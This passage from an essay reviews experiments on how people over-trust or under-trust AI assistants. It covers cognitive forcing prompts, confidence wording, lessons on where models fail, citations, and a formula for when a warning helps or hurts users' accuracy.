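| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, the share fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the meals the AI got wrong, people in the forcing designs still did much worse than people with no AI.

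Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. They base this on correlations between participants, since those who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. But average ratings differed little between designs. When participants rated how much they wanted to use the system often, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, again not a significant difference, though participants found the forcing designs more complex.

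In a later trial, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a fixed AI plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group considered what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

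The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if group accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the one that just clicked "Proceed". A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, suggests that the assumptions prompt made feedback less accurate than no prompt did. But it also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so its codes for right and wrong feedback may be swapped, in which case the prompt made feedback more accurate.

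Participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, although it had worse results. A company that chose safeguards based on user preference could therefore choose less effective ones.

Neither kind of forcing needs an answer key, so a designer could add either to any question, including one about values. But a pause helps only if people can work something out during it. Participants had some chance of doing so, since those without AI found the right ingredient in about half the meals, but 30 seconds of thought won't teach the shop owner contract law. A question about assumptions might help her more, because she knows things the assistant doesn't. If the assistant asked her what its answer assumes, she might notice that the answer treats the clause as the whole agreement, and remember the email in which the supplier waived the penalty.

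### Saying how sure the system is

A language model calculates probabilities for possible answers, but people usually see only the finished text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost. Participants read answers and explanations from three models, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' probabilities.

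One measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people's estimates scored 59% to 60%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that people didn't get from the explanations.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades people by making many claims. In both cases, people seem to treat quantity as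 a sign of quality.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's probability. They set two cut-offs, θ₁ and θ₂, and chose the wording by this rule:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

Here p is the model's probability that its answer is right. The researchers kept only the judgements in which a participant had seen the wording the rule would choose. In these judgements, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But nobody used an assistant that followed the rule throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether people would learn to rely on its wording or start to ignore it.

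Matching the wording to the probability did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to do better, and the experiment gave them nobody else to ask. A well-placed "I am not sure" could be more useful to the shop owner, because she can take her question to a lawyer.

Developers need questions with known answers to check whether a model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. A model that passes this test on exam questions may still be overconfident about a real contract. There is no such percentage for a value judgement, but the assistant could still say that informed people disagree, which is a factual claim that users can check.

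### Teaching people where a system fails

Researchers can teach people in advance which questions a system tends to get wrong, instead of marking each answer. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) presents an algorithm that finds groups of similar questions where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words.

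In each lesson, a participant tried an example and learned whether she and the AI had been right. She then read a description of the whole group, with figures for how well people and the AI did on it. The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred road images and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. They also tested labels that appeared next to the AI's answer and recommended using or ignoring it. These are the average accuracies:

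| Condition | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and labels, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and labels, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on the images by about 5 points, the only statistically significant improvement over unaided use of the AI. They made no difference on the exam questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was little to gain on these questions because the AI was so much better at them than the participants, and that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes already indicated uncertainty.

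Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons. They first asked whether a model's errors form groups large enough to be worth teaching, and used two measures:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{W_G}{W},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{W_G}{R_G}$$

W is the number of questions the model gets wrong overall, and W_G and R_G are the numbers it gets wrong and right within group G. If an assistant makes 100 errors, 30 of them about leases, and answers 60 lease questions correctly, leases have a coverage (W_G/W) of 30% and an error ratio (W_G/R_G) of 0.5. The researchers treated an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as the minimum for a lesson.

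On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups above this threshold, which together covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%. A user who learned to recognize that group perfectly would still have no warning of about nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors. If newer models follow the same pattern, users will have fewer simple lessons to learn as models improve, and less reason to expect the remaining errors.

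Stringham and colleagues also argue that accuracy is the wrong test of a lesson, because someone may know that the AI is probably wrong and still be unable to answer the question. They repeated the exam experiment with 20 people and measured how well each could predict the model's failures. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 predicted them better. But the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They also answered the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, and there was no comparison group without lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

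Participants' success at predicting failures also varied by subject, rising from 60% to 92% in elementary mathematics but falling from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The 20 questions covered more than a dozen subjects, so each figure rests on very few questions. Still, Stringham and colleagues think people applied some lessons to questions where those lessons didn't hold. People can therefore misapply a lesson about where an AI fails to other tasks, much as they can misplace trust.

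Lessons of this kind need an answer key for many similar questions, and someone has to prepare the lessons again when the model changes. They could work for exam-style legal questions, but not for questions about rent caps where the dispute is about values, because no one can list the model's errors there.

### Field labels and separate interfaces

Two remedies aimed directly at the spread of trust between tasks are still proposals. An assistant could show how reliable it is in each field, for instance 95% on invoicing programs and 65% on contract questions. Or a company could give the same model a separate interface for each task, so the shop owner wouldn't ask about her contract in the window where she had just watched it repair her code. Biswas and colleagues discuss what their results mean for the design of such systems, but their experiment tested neither remedy.

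The exam experiment is the closest to a trial of field labels, because its algorithm used subject names to form some of its groups. When people saw the labels without lessons, their accuracy was 5 points lower and they took 6 seconds longer per question. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The labels also gave instructions instead of the AI's accuracy, and everyone had already seen a card with general information about its performance. The trial therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a plain accuracy figure for each field.

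Telling people which field a question belongs to may not be enough to keep their trust in each field separate. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, every question was labeled as mathematics or trivia, but confident errors on one type still lowered bets on the other. Separate interfaces could also fail, since Richardson and colleagues found that one algorithm's bad performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

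A trial of separate interfaces would be fairly simple. Participants would all watch a model repair programs and then rate its legal answers, but half would get those answers from what looked like a different product. If separation works, seeing the model succeed with code should raise trust in the legal answers less in that half. Unlike separate interfaces, labels showing the assistant's reliability in each field require questions with known answers. A score from tidy exam questions might make the assistant look more reliable than it is when working from a client's incomplete account of her dispute.

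### Giving people something to check

An assistant can make part of an uncheckable answer checkable by citing sources. A user can open a source and check whether it supports the claim, even if nobody has an answer key for the whole question. But in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that citations increased people's trust in a commercial chatbot's answers even when the citations were random. They showed people answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random.

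People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed weak support, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, since participants chose whether to look. An experiment that required some participants to open the sources would separate these explanations.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a similar result from a preregistered randomised experiment on a large, nationally representative US sample. On average, people trusted AI search less than traditional search, but links and citations, even wrong or invented ones, raised their trust in it. A citation the user never opens can therefore increase over-deference.

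If the answer quoted the relevant passage beside each claim, the shop owner could check the claim by comparing two sentences instead of reading a whole judgment. Splitting an answer into separate claims would show her which ones she can look up, though a long answer may contain more than she has time to check. Both methods could also lead her to trust the answer too much. Pareek and colleagues found that trust can spread from the parts of a task people can evaluate to the parts they can't, so ten accurate quotations might make a weak conclusion look better supported than it is.

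Another approach is to have two AI models argue opposite sides and let the user judge between them. If one argues that the clause is enforceable, the other has a reason to point out a case that the first left out. Even without knowing the law, the user can notice when one side doesn't answer an objection, and Goldman counts answering objections as some evidence of expertise. She may still choose the more skilful arguer over the correct one, and researchers can measure how often this happens only on questions with known answers. A debate about a rent cap could show which facts and priorities each side depends on, but the audience's verdict wouldn't show whose priorities are right.

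### When caution does harm

Warnings can also lead people to ignore a system that is better than they are. In the exam experiment, the AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, yet people who saw labels but had no lessons used its answer on 34% of questions, compared with 40% for people who had neither. Similarly, in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when participants rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

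Not every safeguard makes people reject more good output. In the writing trial by Ghosh and colleagues, people with no prompt were the most likely to reject good drafts, though the differences between groups were not significant.

Whether a safeguard helps overall depends on how often the AI is right:

$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-p)\,G-p\,L$$

Here p is the AI's accuracy, G is how much the safeguard improves people's accuracy on questions the AI gets wrong, and L is how much it lowers their accuracy on questions the AI gets right. In the meal experiment, G was 19 points for choosing the ingredient to remove. The published averages imply that L was about 5 points, with accuracy on the meals the AI got right at 67% in the forcing designs compared with 72%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, and accuracy over all meals rose by only 1 point.

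If these effects stayed the same for other systems, forcing would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. It would lower the shop owner's accuracy by about 4 points on programming requests, where the assistant in the earlier example is right 95% of the time. It would raise her accuracy by about 3 points on legal questions, where the assistant is right 65% of the time. These figures are rough because L comes from rounded averages with wide margins of error and could be close to zero. They also assume that she can judge a contract as well as participants could judge a plate of food.

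A company that puts the same warning on every answer may therefore make people worse at using AI for code while making them better at using it for law. To avoid this, it needs at least a rough estimate of p for each field. A value judgement has no p, so accuracy can't justify making people think first. A better reason would be that people who work out their own view of rent caps are more likely to understand it than people who accept the assistant's.
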